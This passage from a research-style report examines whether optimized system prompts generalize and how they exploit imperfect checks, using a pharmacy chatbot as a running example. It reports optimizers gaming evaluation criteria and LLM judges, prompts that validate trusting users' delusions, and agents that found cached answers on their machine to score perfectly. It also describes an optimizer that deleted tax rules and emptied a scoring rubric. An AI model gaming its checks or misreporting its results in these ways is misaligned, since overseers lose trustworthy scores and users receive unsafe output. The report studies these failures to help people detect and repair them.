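If a prompt is fixed before anyone sees the cases, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of its true rate exceeding its observed rate by more than a margin m is at most e^(−2nm²). But an optimizer picks its prompt after seeing the cases, so the guarantee has to cover every prompt it could have picked. The proof therefore divides the total risk δ among all prompts, giving each one the share δ × P(p). The probabilities P(p) add up to no more than one, so the shares add up to no more than δ. Setting e^(−2nm²) equal to a prompt's share and solving for m gives the square root in the formula.

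The n cases can therefore be the working cases, as long as the prior comes from a model that hasn't seen them. An optimizer model that has just read the failures would assign a high probability to its own rewrite, but that probability can't be used as the prior.

Here are the margins for δ = 0.05 at the assumed 2 nats per token:

| Prompt length | Information content | Margin with 1,000 cases | Margin with 10,000 cases |
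|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 100 nats | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 1,500 tokens | 3,000 nats | more than 1 | 0.39 |

A 50-token prompt that fails 2% of 10,000 cases has a true failure rate of at most about 9%. For the 1,500-token prompt with 1,000 cases, the bound is useless because it doesn't rule out any failure rate.

Much of the short prompt's advantage comes from its fluency. If every string of tokens were equally likely, each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 would contribute 10.8 nats instead of 2, and the margin for 50 tokens and 1,000 cases would rise from 0.23 to 0.52.

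Akinwande and colleagues calculated a bound of this type, with slightly different constants, for their image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier using one set of prompts misclassified 2.3% of the training images and 2.8% of the test images, and the bound was 6.3%. On ImageNet, which is much harder, the figures for handwritten prompts were 24.3%, 25.6% and 31.9%. These bounds are unusually tight for deep learning, where such bounds often exceed 100%.

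With little data, the same method overfitted. Given 20 images per class of CIFAR-10, or 200 in all, the search found prompts that misclassified 2.0% of the training images but 13.8% of the test images. The bound on test error was 63.4%, which was correct but too loose to be useful. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal representation of the same 200 images misclassified only 3.8% of the test images, even though its bound was 259%, which is meaningless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. So when the bound is useless, this particular argument can't rule out overfitting, but that isn't evidence that the system overfits.

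The pharmacy is in that situation, since its 40 working cases give a margin above 1 even for a 50-token prompt. The optimizer could not have fitted the prompt to the 200 fresh cases, so for those the term for P(p) disappears and the margin is about 0.09 whatever the prompt's length. The bound is useful mainly for explaining why refined prompts might generalize, because a developer can more easily find out whether a particular prompt does by testing it on fresh cases.

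### Choosing a better prior

Choosing a prior that gives good prompts higher probability can tighten the bound. For example, a question about hate speech is much more likely to appear in a prompt for a hate-speech detector than in text generally.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested this on one task, detecting hate speech in online comments, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 150 to 300 examples. They calculated P(p) mainly in two ways, either giving the language model no context or first giving it a sentence saying that what followed was a prompt for detecting hate speech. An optimizer then searched for the prompt with the lowest 90% confidence bound on its error rate.

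Without context, the winning prompt was "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?", with an information content of 44.5 nats and a bound of 88%. With the explanatory sentence, it was "Is this hate speech?", with 17.4 nats and a bound of 47%. The bound improved partly because the optimizer had tested the second prompt on more examples. Recalculating both bounds for the same number of examples lowered the first to 73%. A prior fitted to successful prompts from an earlier run gave a bound of 70%, or 59% after the same adjustment.

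The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a test error of 11%, so the best bound, 47%, was still about four times too high. An error rate of 47% is barely better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, but getting a bound below 50% with so few examples is an achievement for this kind of theory.

Favoring predictable prompts may also have lowered test error in this experiment. When the optimizer selected for accuracy alone, it produced a 30-word question listing race, religion, ethnicity and other characteristics. This question had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1%. The four-word question had a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%. The confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

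These prompts can also be used to roughly check the assumption of 2 nats per token. The 30-word question came to 83 nats, or a little over 2 per token counting punctuation, while the four-word question came to more than 3 per token. The assumption seems about right for longer text when the prior includes the task, but too low for very short prompts.

### A prompt trained on two problems

The most surprising evidence for generalization comes from mathematics. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tuned a system prompt for a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Tuning on all 30 problems from 2024 barely helped, but tuning on two of them produced a prompt that raised scores on later competitions, including HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

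| Percentage of problems solved | Original model | Tuned on all 30 | Tuned on two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 47.0 | 47.2 | 54.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 62.2 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 40.7 | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 27.9 | 27.0 | 29.4 |

The same prompt also helped a larger model from the Qwen3 family.

Gao and colleagues explain the result by separating two reasons why candidate prompts get different scores. Some prompts are better than others, and the target model's answers vary at random between attempts. An optimizer can learn only from the real differences between prompts. On AIME, the random variation was larger, and adding problems shrank the real differences, because a prompt that helped with one problem often hurt with another and the effects cancelled out. The researchers therefore scored a group of candidate prompts many times on every problem, estimated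 how much of the variation was random, and kept the pair of problems on which the prompts really differed most.

The method trains one model to write system prompts by rewarding it when the target model answers correctly. The prompt-writing model never reads the problems, so it can't copy anything from them, which probably also helps the prompts generalize. The winning prompt told the target model to think aloud without editing, and to include its doubts and dead ends. GEPA's optimizer model does read the problems, and in the same study it wrote a prompt with a passage about line segments of fixed length between two axes. That prompt scored 46.9% on AIME 2025, no better than the original model.

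The theory in the previous sections can't explain this success, since any bound based on two cases is useless. A better explanation is that the target model could already solve more problems than it usually did, and a general instruction about how to think brought out that ability. Safety prompts may work similarly when the target model can already answer safely and needs only an instruction to do so.

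Every test was a mathematics competition, though. A second pair of problems raised the AIME 2025 score less, to 50.1%, and with a smaller target model the best pair added only about one point. Tuning on a single problem raised the score on that problem but did little for the others, and in one case lowered the AIME 2025 score to 45.0%.

On a test of following precise instructions, prompts overfit when trained on fewer cases. As Gao and colleagues reduced the training set from 64 cases to 16, 4 and 1, the improvement on the training cases grew from 15 points to 38, while the score on new cases fell from 39.5% to 35.4%, almost back to the original model's 35.0%. The researchers think this test differs from competition problems because a prompt that helps with one instruction-following case tends to help with the others, so adding cases doesn't obscure which prompts work better. Refusing dangerous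 requests may be more like following instructions than solving competition problems. If so, a safety prompt needs many training cases rather than two well-chosen ones.

### Refined prompts are often long

The bound is most informative for 50-token prompts, but optimizers usually produce much longer ones. In a comparison of methods for program-writing tasks, *HERO* (2026) reports final prompts of 1,400 to 2,500 tokens for its own method, which it presents as compact, and 17,000 to 53,000 tokens for ACE, which accumulates lessons in a playbook. The 1,500-token prompt in the table of margins is therefore realistic.

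Some of the added length doesn't improve performance. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, found that GEPA's prompts averaged 1,878 characters over seven tasks, while prompts from a method that analyzes all the errors together before rewriting averaged 1,004 and scored 3.8 points higher. They think GEPA accumulates overlapping rules because it uses only a few errors at a time. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) describes prompts that kept growing after their scores had levelled off, and *TextReg* (2026) describes growth through narrow, case-specific rules as common when prompts overfit.

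In theory, even a short prompt can memorize its cases. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that once a prompt's length passes a certain fraction of the number of cases, there is some model and some source of cases for which a prompt succeeds on almost all the cases it was fitted to and fails on almost all others. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 95-point gap between fitted and new cases, the threshold is only 18 tokens for 40 cases, or about 430 for 1,000. The proof uses an artificial model, so it doesn't predict how real ones behave. But it does mean that the case for generalization can't rest on prompt length alone. It also depends on real models responding to the ordinary meaning of prompts.

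There is good evidence that optimized prompts often generalize, even when they are very long. In *Self-Refining Prompt Induction for Streaming Text-to-SQL*, Rossiello, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026) refined a prompt for an assistant that turns English questions into database queries. The optimizer model worked through failures among 335 examples, with instructions to write general rules and not to copy names or values. It expanded the prompt from 337 characters to about 60,000, after some compression. For a prompt that long and so few examples, the margin in the bound would be greater than 4.

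Still, on 257 questions from three business areas that the optimizer had never seen, the target model's average score from three LLM judges rose from 85.3% to 97.5%. The same prompt raised the scores of six other models by 7 to 19 points. The test was less demanding because the new questions reused the query patterns of the old ones, and the judges that graded the answers had also guided the optimization.

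Such a prompt also contains less than its length suggests. In a separate experiment, Rossiello and colleagues had a model shorten a similar prompt from 68,000 characters to 32,000, and the score fell by only 0.2 points. At 15,000 characters, it had fallen by 0.8 points. Most of the text was evidently repetition or detail that the target model didn't need. A developer could use the same procedure to remove unneeded rules from a safety prompt, leaving fewer that might misfire.

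Their records also suggest that fixing one failure can cause others. Before accepting a rewrite, the system rechecked a sample of questions that the assistant had previously answered correctly. In the later rounds, 88 rewrites fixed their target failure, but the system rejected 52 of them because more than one of the rechecked answers now failed. Some of those rejections may reflect random variation in the answers or the judging. Still, the count is a good reason to follow every rewrite with a retest of requests that already worked.

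### What the bound leaves out

Safety cases are rarely independent. Developers often write a few dozen dangerous scenarios and have a language model reword them, or they collect logs in which one user asks the same thing several times. If 1,000 cases consist of 50 scenarios with 20 wordings each, and all the wordings of a scenario pass or fail together, the effective number of cases is 50. The margin for a 50-token prompt then rises from 0.23 to just over 1. People who want to break a chatbot's rules are a harder problem, because they look for whatever the developers didn't test, and no sample of past requests represents what they will try next.

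The bound is also too coarse for rare disasters. A pharmacy might tolerate one dangerous dose in 10,000 replies, and a margin of 7 percentage points is too wide to show whether it has met that standard. Madras and colleagues use a formula that gives smaller margins when the observed failure rate is close to zero. For a 50-token prompt with no failures in 10,000 cases, the margin is about 2 points, which is still 200 times the tolerable rate.

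Finally, the "true failure rate" in the bound is only the rate at which the check would reject the prompt's outputs over an unlimited number of new cases. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) makes a related distinction between estimation error, which comes from limited data, and error due to misalignment, which more data doesn't remove. For the pharmacy's refined prompt, the bound applies to the 7% of fresh replies that the judge rejected, not the 12% that the pharmacist found unsafe.

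## The case that the check itself is the weak point

If the pharmacy tested its refined prompt on 20,000 fresh questions instead of 200, it would know very precisely how often the LLM judge rejects the chatbot's replies, but it would learn nothing about the dangerous replies that the judge passes. People who think the check is the weak point begin their argument with this limit.

Leaving aside false alarms, in which the check rejects a safe reply, a prompt's score depends on two things:

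**measured failure rate = real failure rate × share of real failures that the check catches**

In the invented example, the judge caught 60 of the seed prompt's 62 dangerous replies (97%) but only 14 of the refined prompt's 24 (58%). So refinement made dangerous replies rarer, but it also made the remaining ones harder for the judge to recognize. The optimizer gets the same credit for either change because its only feedback is the number of dangerous replies the judge catches.

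The equation also shows that a judge's errors don't change which prompt the optimizer picks if the judge catches the same share of dangerous replies under every prompt. If that share were 58%, the measured rate of dangerous replies would always be too low, but it would rise and fall with the real rate. To make their case, proponents therefore have to show that refinement pushes outputs toward the mistakes that raise the score, not just that checks make mistakes.

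### How search finds a check's errors

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi compares three ways to optimize a language model against an imperfect check. Developers can train the model's weights, generate several outputs and return the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection), or rewrite the prompt. All three favor whatever the check overrates.

Whether a change to a model exploits a faulty check depends more on the change's direction than on its size, so prompts are not necessarily safer just because they can change a model's behaviour less than other methods. Wahi gives a small example in which a model gives three answers equally often. All three are worthless, but the check wrongly gives full marks to the second. One change to the model raises the first answer from 33% to 70%, and the check's average score drops from 0.33 to 0.15. Another change raises the second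 answer from 33% to 40%, and the score rises with it. By a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the first change is about twenty times as large, yet only the second exploits the check.

Wahi then works through a model with five possible answers, each with a starting frequency, a true quality and a score from the check. In one version, the check overrates two poor answers that the model rarely gives. In the other, it overrates the model's most common answer, which is worthless. Simple formulas stand in for the three methods. The one for prompting can shift probability in only one direction or its opposite, and only by a limited amount. Wahi's numbers give these averages for true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1:

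| | Check overrates two rare answers | Check overrates the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Stand-in for training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best of 4,096 outputs | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Stand-in for prompting | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The check's score rose in all six cases. The limits on prompting protected against overrated answers when those answers were rare, because prompting couldn't concentrate on them, but gave almost no protection when the overrated answer was already common.

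Real prompts don't follow Wahi's formula, so these figures don't measure how often language models exploit their checks. But they suggest that a refined prompt is likely to exploit flaws that reward behavior close to what the target model already does. For a safety prompt, that behavior would include disclaimers, a cautious tone and stock advice to see a professional, which chat models already produce often.

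A training experiment supports part of this. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of empty answer and how often the judge accepted it. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs, each time starting with the kind of answer for which the product of those two rates was highest. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first exploit in only six of those runs. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, where it seldom earned a reward for a genuine attempt.

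The researchers had to plant the empty answers in the model first, because it rarely produced them on its own. A prompt optimizer may not need this step. The optimizer model can read a judge's written explanations, infer what the judge rewards, and write an instruction that makes a rare kind of answer common in a single step. Prompt optimization may therefore exploit rarer flaws than Wahi's stand-in could. Someone who can tamper with the feedback can also steer the optimizer toward a harmful prompt without finding any flaw in the check.

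### Prompts that game their criteria

*PrefPO* (2026) measures how often optimized prompts game the criteria they have to meet. The study used 148 tasks from a benchmark of precise instructions, such as writing a blog post under 300 words, and a program checked each answer. GPT-4o had failed each task at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-5 then rewrote each task's prompt for up to 15 rounds.

The researchers compared TextGrad, an established optimizer that turns written criticism into edits, with their own method, PrefPO. In PrefPO, a model compares two outputs, and an optimizer model rewrites the prompt that produced the worse one. A variant called PrefPO-Minimal also tells the optimizer model to change the prompt as little as possible.

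They call a prompt "hacked" if it games the evaluation criteria in undesirable ways. Some hacked prompts tightened a numerical limit, for example by asking for 200 words when the task allowed 300, or for exactly 65 sentences when it required at least 50. Others banned words that the task allowed. GPT-4.1 read each prompt and classified it by a majority of three votes.

| Optimizer | Prompts flagged as hacked | Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | Average length relative to the original |
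|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 86% | 84.5% | 14.7 times |
| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% | 4.7 times |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 times |

TextGrad's prompts were more than twice as likely as PrefPO's to be hacks. Its two-point lead in tasks passed is well within the margin of error, so most of the hacking apparently did little to raise its pass rate.

No person checked these classifications, and GPT-4.1 also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized prompts. If it raised false alarms at that rate throughout and missed no real cases, the true figures would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. It may also wrongly flag long prompts more often, which would inflate TextGrad's figure. The difference between the optimizers is probably real, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

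None of these prompts fooled the check, either, since a 200-word post does contain fewer than 300 words. They harmed things the check doesn't measure, such as whether the post has room for what the user wanted. A comparable safety prompt might forbid the pharmacy's chatbot from recommending more than half the maximum dose. The judge would be right to call every reply safe, but customers who needed a full dose would get bad advice. So the 86% figure is evidence that optimizers overshoot their criteria, and much weaker evidence that they get dangerous replies past a judge.

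Some incidents from commercial systems come closer to that. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of automated prompt optimization for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. It reports the rewrite that raised a judge's approval rate without improving the system's precision. The judge compared the system's explanations with a human reviewer's, and the optimizer model had the system begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favored.

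Some of the rise in approval from 23.1% to 80.0% may have been deserved. In another case, the judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so the original 23.1% may have been too low. But if so, the score reflected vocabulary both before and after the rewrite.

Other incidents began with faults in the machinery around the judge:

- An optimizer that was meant to improve a judge's prompt replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose that the grading software couldn't parse, so the software recorded a score of 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop chose the empty prompt as its winner. A person noticed during an audit.
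- A data pipeline labeled contracts as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from their records. One of them lacked mandatory tax clauses. The system correctly reported the omission, the judge counted the report as an error, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt.
- Some agents found cached answers on the computer where they were running and scored 47 out of 47 on a test of contract analysis. Without access to those files, the same system scored 68.1%. The cheating came to light because one reference answer was absurd: it required the agent to report an ordinary period as a serious violation. No honest agent would have passed that case.

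More cases would not have fixed any of these problems. In the second incident, a larger set from the same pipeline would have contained more wrong labels, and the optimizer would have been even more likely to delete the tax rules.

It is hard to say how common such incidents are, because Wahi reports them from one group's own systems and selected them because they went wrong. Over roughly fifty rounds of optimization, automatic safeguards recorded 13 rejections. Eleven were for falling scores or breaches of editing rules, and only two (the empty rubric and the cached answers) involved a misleadingly high score. The true number of misleadingly high scores could be higher, since a prompt that only adopts a judge's vocabulary would pass all of those safeguards.

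### How often the checks are wrong

Wahi's team also tuned an LLM judge to rate code quality on a five-point scale. Its ratings exactly matched those of senior engineers on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but with the same prompt it matched the reference ratings on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The full set includes the original 15, so the judge apparently matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. A judge's prompt can evidently overfit its calibration cases, just as a safety prompt can overfit its working set.

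The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers rated only the 15 tuning directories. Another language model, tuned to the engineers' ratings, rated the other 39, so some of the disagreement may come from that model's errors.

The team revised the judge's instructions four times, adding definitions to counter its leniency and limits on the scores for known defects, but agreement never rose above its initial 46.3%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that constraining the form of the output works better than advising the judge what to value. This is plausible, but the gain over the first version is three directories out of 54, which could easily be luck.

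The direction of the judge's errors is more worrying than their number. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would eventually run out of memory and crash; a human expert had given the same service 1. It also gave 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and described that error handling as defensive. An optimizer can't exploit random errors, but if a judge consistently gives high scores to work that only looks careful, the optimizer can raise its score by making the work look more careful.

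### How a judge's wording changes its verdicts

The same judge model can also give very different results under different instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers under 12 judge prompts, all with the same definition of harm. The judge marked 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful under one prompt and 37.5% under another. Even among prompts with the same structure and framing, a change of phrasing moved the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

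Most of this movement came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set. The share of answers marked harmful swung by 39.6 points for copyright but by no more than 5.4 for any other category. People disagree about how closely an answer may follow a protected text, so the judge's wording probably has more influence there. The swing for requests about chemical and biological harm was only 4.3 points, but the average rate in that category was 5.5%, so the swing could still make one model look much safer than another. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was right.

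For prompt refinement, the judge's wording matters mainly if it changes which candidate wins. Zhang compared models rather than system prompts. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 judge prompts, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rates were similar, swapped places depending on the wording. The best few candidates in a search are often similar too, so the judge's wording may well decide which one the developers deploy. A difference as large as the one between the pharmacy's seed and refined prompts would be much more likely to persist under different wording.

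### Errors that cancel out in the average

A static analyzer avoids the problem of wording because it applies fixed rules, but those rules can be wrong. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for one specified weakness, and judged 61% secure. Semgrep, the analyzer used in the SecureForge experiments, rated 60% secure, so the reviewers and Semgrep appear to agree almost perfectly.

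On individual programs, however, Semgrep matched the reviewers only 65% of the time. It missed 46% of the vulnerable programs, and 48% of its warnings were for programs the reviewers considered secure. The two kinds of error happened to cancel out in the total. A tool that labeled every program secure would have matched the reviewers 61% of the time, and CodeQL, another widely used analyzer, did no better than that.

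Semgrep may be somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest, since a program the reviewers passed could still contain a weakness they weren't looking for. The programs also came from tasks designed to provoke particular weaknesses, so the error rates may differ on ordinary code.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how misleading a perfect Semgrep score could be. Suppose a refined prompt fixes every weakness that Semgrep correctly flags, removes its false alarms and changes nothing else. The share of programs with warnings would fall from 40% to zero, but the share with real weaknesses would fall from 39% to about 18%. Developers who relied on Semgrep alone would wrongly conclude that no weaknesses remained.

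The true result could be better or worse than that. A general rule, such as never building a database query from raw user input, could also prevent weaknesses that Semgrep misses. But the target model could instead learn to avoid the patterns that trigger warnings and leave the weaknesses in place. Semgrep's score would be perfect in both cases. People who expect generalization are betting that optimizer models will mostly write general rules.

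### Reading the exploit in the prompt

Defenders of prompt optimization have a good reply, which is that a person can read an exploit in the prompt and delete it, because the instructions are written in English. When training teaches a model to exploit a flaw, the exploit is hidden in billions of weights.

Biddulph and Carroll tested this idea in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They ran GEPA and reinforcement learning, a kind of training that adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward, in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards:

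- The model answered multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Where there was a hint, the reward went to the answer that followed it.
- Simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. The reward favored agreement with users who had trusted AI uncritically in the past, but not with skeptical ones.
- The model built chains of words linked by common phrases and then criticized its own work. An LLM grader read the criticism and could mark the chain down for any flaw the model admitted, so it paid to sound confident.

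In all three settings, the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit in "a significant majority of cases," according to Biddulph and Carroll. Models trained to exploit the rewards at similar rates mentioned the exploit less consistently in their written reasoning. The problem was obvious in one GEPA prompt, which told the model to check each user's history, sort users into skeptics and believers, debunk the skeptics' ideas and validate the believers' ideas.

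The comparison is slightly biased against training, because the researchers chose settings where a model can exploit the reward without reasoning step by step, which is where written reasoning reveals the least. But for someone reviewing a system prompt, it matters more that the optimizer usually wrote the exploit into the prompt.

The researchers then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit and keep the rest, a step they call sanitization. In general, the flawed reward fell, the reward for what the researchers wanted rose, and the model exploited the flaw less often. The useful instructions in the refined prompts still worked without the bad ones, so a developer who finds an exploit may be able to keep much of a refined prompt's benefit.

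Sanitization sometimes left in instructions that still caused exploitation, though less of it. In the multiple-choice setting, some hints took the form of a fake grading script. A line describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In the setting with trusting users, a leftover instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model endorse users' delusions with pseudoscience. Neither line states an exploit, but Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could still spot such oddities, which seems reasonable for these two examples.

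A prompt need not mention a flaw that the target model already exploits under the seed prompt, because the optimizer has no reason to add an instruction about it. In an early version of the word-chain setting, for example, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimization. In Wahi's five-answer model, prompting most severely exploited the flaws close to ordinary behaviour. The exploits that prompts reach most easily may therefore also be the ones that reviewers are least likely to find in the prompt.

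Biddulph and Carroll also knew what they were looking for, and the exploits in their work look bad when stated in plain English. Wahi's incidents are a harder test. Anyone who opened the prompt with the empty rubric would have seen a problem, but only a reviewer who compared the new prompt with the old one would see that the tax rules had been deleted. A reviewer could easily mistake a preamble full of correct legal terms for house style.

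The problem in the pharmacy's prompt would be even harder to spot. Suppose the optimizer had added the line "Begin by advising the customer to consult a pharmacist or doctor." Most reviewers would approve of that sentence, and many would have written it themselves. It becomes an exploit only because the judge treats it as a sign that the dose is safe. Deleting it might not prevent any dangerous doses, although the judge might then catch more of them. Someone has to check the actual doses to discover the problem, as the pharmacist did.

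Length also makes prompts hard to review, and few people would carefully read the 60,000-character prompt that Rossiello and colleagues' optimizer produced for database queries. Biddulph and Carroll built a tool that removes the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to the reward. In the setting with trusting users, it left a much shorter prompt that made the sorting of users even easier to see. Because such a tool keeps whatever raises the score, it should preserve an exploit while removing the text around it.

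Reading a refined prompt can also help developers repair the check. From an instruction to follow hints, they can learn that the questions contain hints. If the prompt instructs the model to praise its own word chains, they can see that the grader shouldn't be reading the commentary. To find out why the optimizer had added its line about consulting a doctor, the pharmacy's reviewers could give the judge the same dangerous replies with and without that advice. If the verdicts changed, they would know what to fix before running the optimizer again.

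## Do the gains hold on new cases of the same kind?

People who expect overfitting predict that a refined prompt will do much better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones from the same source, while those who expect generalization predict that most of the improvement will carry over. People who distrust the scoring don't have to predict either result, because a prompt that games a judge can do so just as well on new cases.

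Most of the evidence comes from ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, legal classification and writing research reports. Optimizers probably fit prompts to cases and select the best-scoring prompts in much the same way on safety tasks, so these studies are a fair guide to what can go wrong, but a poorer guide to how much. On most of these tasks the seed prompt fails at least a fifth of the cases, while a deployed chatbot may fail one safety case in a hundred, which leaves an optimizer far fewer failures to learn from. A model can also pass some safety tests by declining to answer, which doesn't work on a mathematics test.

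The studies mostly report how much better the refined prompt did than the seed prompt, both on the cases used for tuning and on held-out cases. The improvement on held-out cases is the gain that carries over to new cases. Comparing improvements rather than raw scores accounts for one set being harder than the other.

### Seventeen refined prompts

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* covers the widest range of tasks. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, in up to three rounds. The models had to decide whether courtroom statements were hearsay, answer exam questions in six subjects, follow precise formatting instructions, solve competition math problems, and remove personal details from requests. Each run had roughly 20 to 60 working cases, 14 to 32 validation cases and 30 to 66 test cases.

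Of 19 runs, 17 ended with a changed prompt. These prompts gained an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation cases and 5.2 on the test cases, so about two-thirds of the validation gain held on the test cases. The validation cases weren't independent evidence, because the optimizer model received their results from the second round on. In nine of the 17 runs, the validation results also determined which prompt was chosen.

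The table gives the seven runs outside the exam subjects, in percentage points:

| Task and target model | Validation change | Test change | Test cases fixed | Test cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Privacy, GPT-4o-mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Formatting instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Formatting instructions, GPT-4o-mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 6 | 4 |
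| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |

The ten edited exam prompts changed much less, gaining 2.9 points in validation and 2.6 on the test.

Privacy is the only one of these tasks that resembles safety, and it went well with both models, though on just 38 test cases.

Twelve of the 17 prompts improved in validation, but three of those twelve got worse on the test: the last two in the table and one for a computer security exam. Each lost a net one test question, which may be noise, because the score also changed by one question on two occasions when the researchers re-ran unchanged prompts.

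The hearsay loss is more convincing because it happened again when the researchers continued that search ten more times from the same first rewrite. In half of the runs, the optimizer model received a report of which cases its last edit had fixed or broken. With the report, validation accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points and test accuracy fell by 5.3. Without it, validation accuracy rose by 2.4 points and test accuracy fell by 5.7. The runs don't amount to ten independent failures, since they shared a first rewrite and the same 49 test cases, but they do show that refinement wasn't helping.

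The counts of fixed and broken cases also matter for safety. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the optimizer wrote a sensible six-step procedure for recognizing hearsay, which fixed seven test cases and broke six. Some of these changes are random. But a pharmacy would want to know if its new prompt turned six safe replies into dangerous ones, even if more replies were safe overall.

### Five hundred tasks on new topics

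*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* has a much larger test set. Its agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. The agent has one system prompt for planning and writing and another for searching. GEPA rewrote both, with GPT-5.5 as the optimizer model and GPT-5.4 as the target model.

Each report received a reward between 0 and 1, with 0 for a wrong answer. A correct answer earned a higher reward if the report's links worked and LLM judges found that its sources were relevant and supported its claims. The working set and the selection set had 24 tasks each, the test set had 500, and no topic appeared in more than one set.

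The average reward on the test set rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). Scores rose on 287 tasks and fell on 147. Two more runs with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112, so the improvement wasn't due to one lucky search. The gain also persisted when a judge from another company re-scored a sample of 12 tasks.

But the same three prompts had gained 0.202, 0.290 and 0.147 on the selection set. A developer who trusted those numbers would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6.

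### Memorized cases and lucky selection

Memorized cases and lucky selection can both produce a gap like this, but they need different remedies. A developer can fix memorization by deleting the copied text from the prompt. Reducing the effect of luck takes more selection cases or repeated runs, and luck is harder to notice because it doesn't show in the prompt's wording.

Memorization looked like the obvious problem in the deep-research agent. The optimizer model had added sections with titles such as "Known Benchmark Facts", which listed working questions with their answers and source addresses. These sections made up 52% of the words in the planning prompt and 39% in the search prompt.

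Yet it can't explain the gap. The selection tasks shared no topics with the working tasks, so answers to the working questions were useless there too. To find out whether the key helped even on the questions it covered, the researchers scored the first run's seed and refined prompts on more questions:

| Questions | Number | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Selection set | 24 | 0.202 |
| The working questions themselves | 24 | 0.090 |
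| New questions on topics in the answer key | 48 | 0.071 |
| New questions on other working topics | 48 | 0.154 |
| Test set, new topics | 500 | 0.079 |

The refined prompt gained about as much on questions whose answers it might contain as on entirely new topics. The agent already answered 92% of the working questions correctly with the seed prompt, so having the answers in the prompt could not have helped much.

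These figures are imprecise. Judging by how much individual tasks varied in the test set, a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, so a modest benefit from the key could have gone undetected. The researchers also deleted the memorized content and tried the rest of the prompt on 100 held-out tasks. The average reward was 0.684 with the seed prompt, 0.731 with the trimmed prompt and 0.767 with the full one. The difference between the trimmed and full prompts could be chance, but the deleted text may also have helped.

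Given the same standard error, luck is a good explanation for the gap. If the true gain was about 0.08, a measured gain of 0.202 would be unusual for one prompt chosen in advance. It is much less surprising for the best of seven candidates, because the highest score tends to include a favorable error.

The researchers also argue that memorization does not explain the gap between selection and test gains, because the gap varied too much across the three runs, from 0.034 to 0.160. This argument is weaker, because each run produced a different prompt, and the amount of memorization may differ between prompts.

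Memorization can raise accuracy on other tasks. In a side experiment, *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* tested an earlier version of its optimizer on 64 hearsay cases. Refinement raised accuracy on these cases from 68.8% to 73.4% when they were withheld from the optimizer model, and accuracy reached 95.3% when the model received them as feedback. A hearsay question has only two possible answers and the seed prompt got almost a third of them wrong, so hints about specific cases helped a lot. The experiment doesn't distinguish copied answers from rules that happened to suit those 64 cases.

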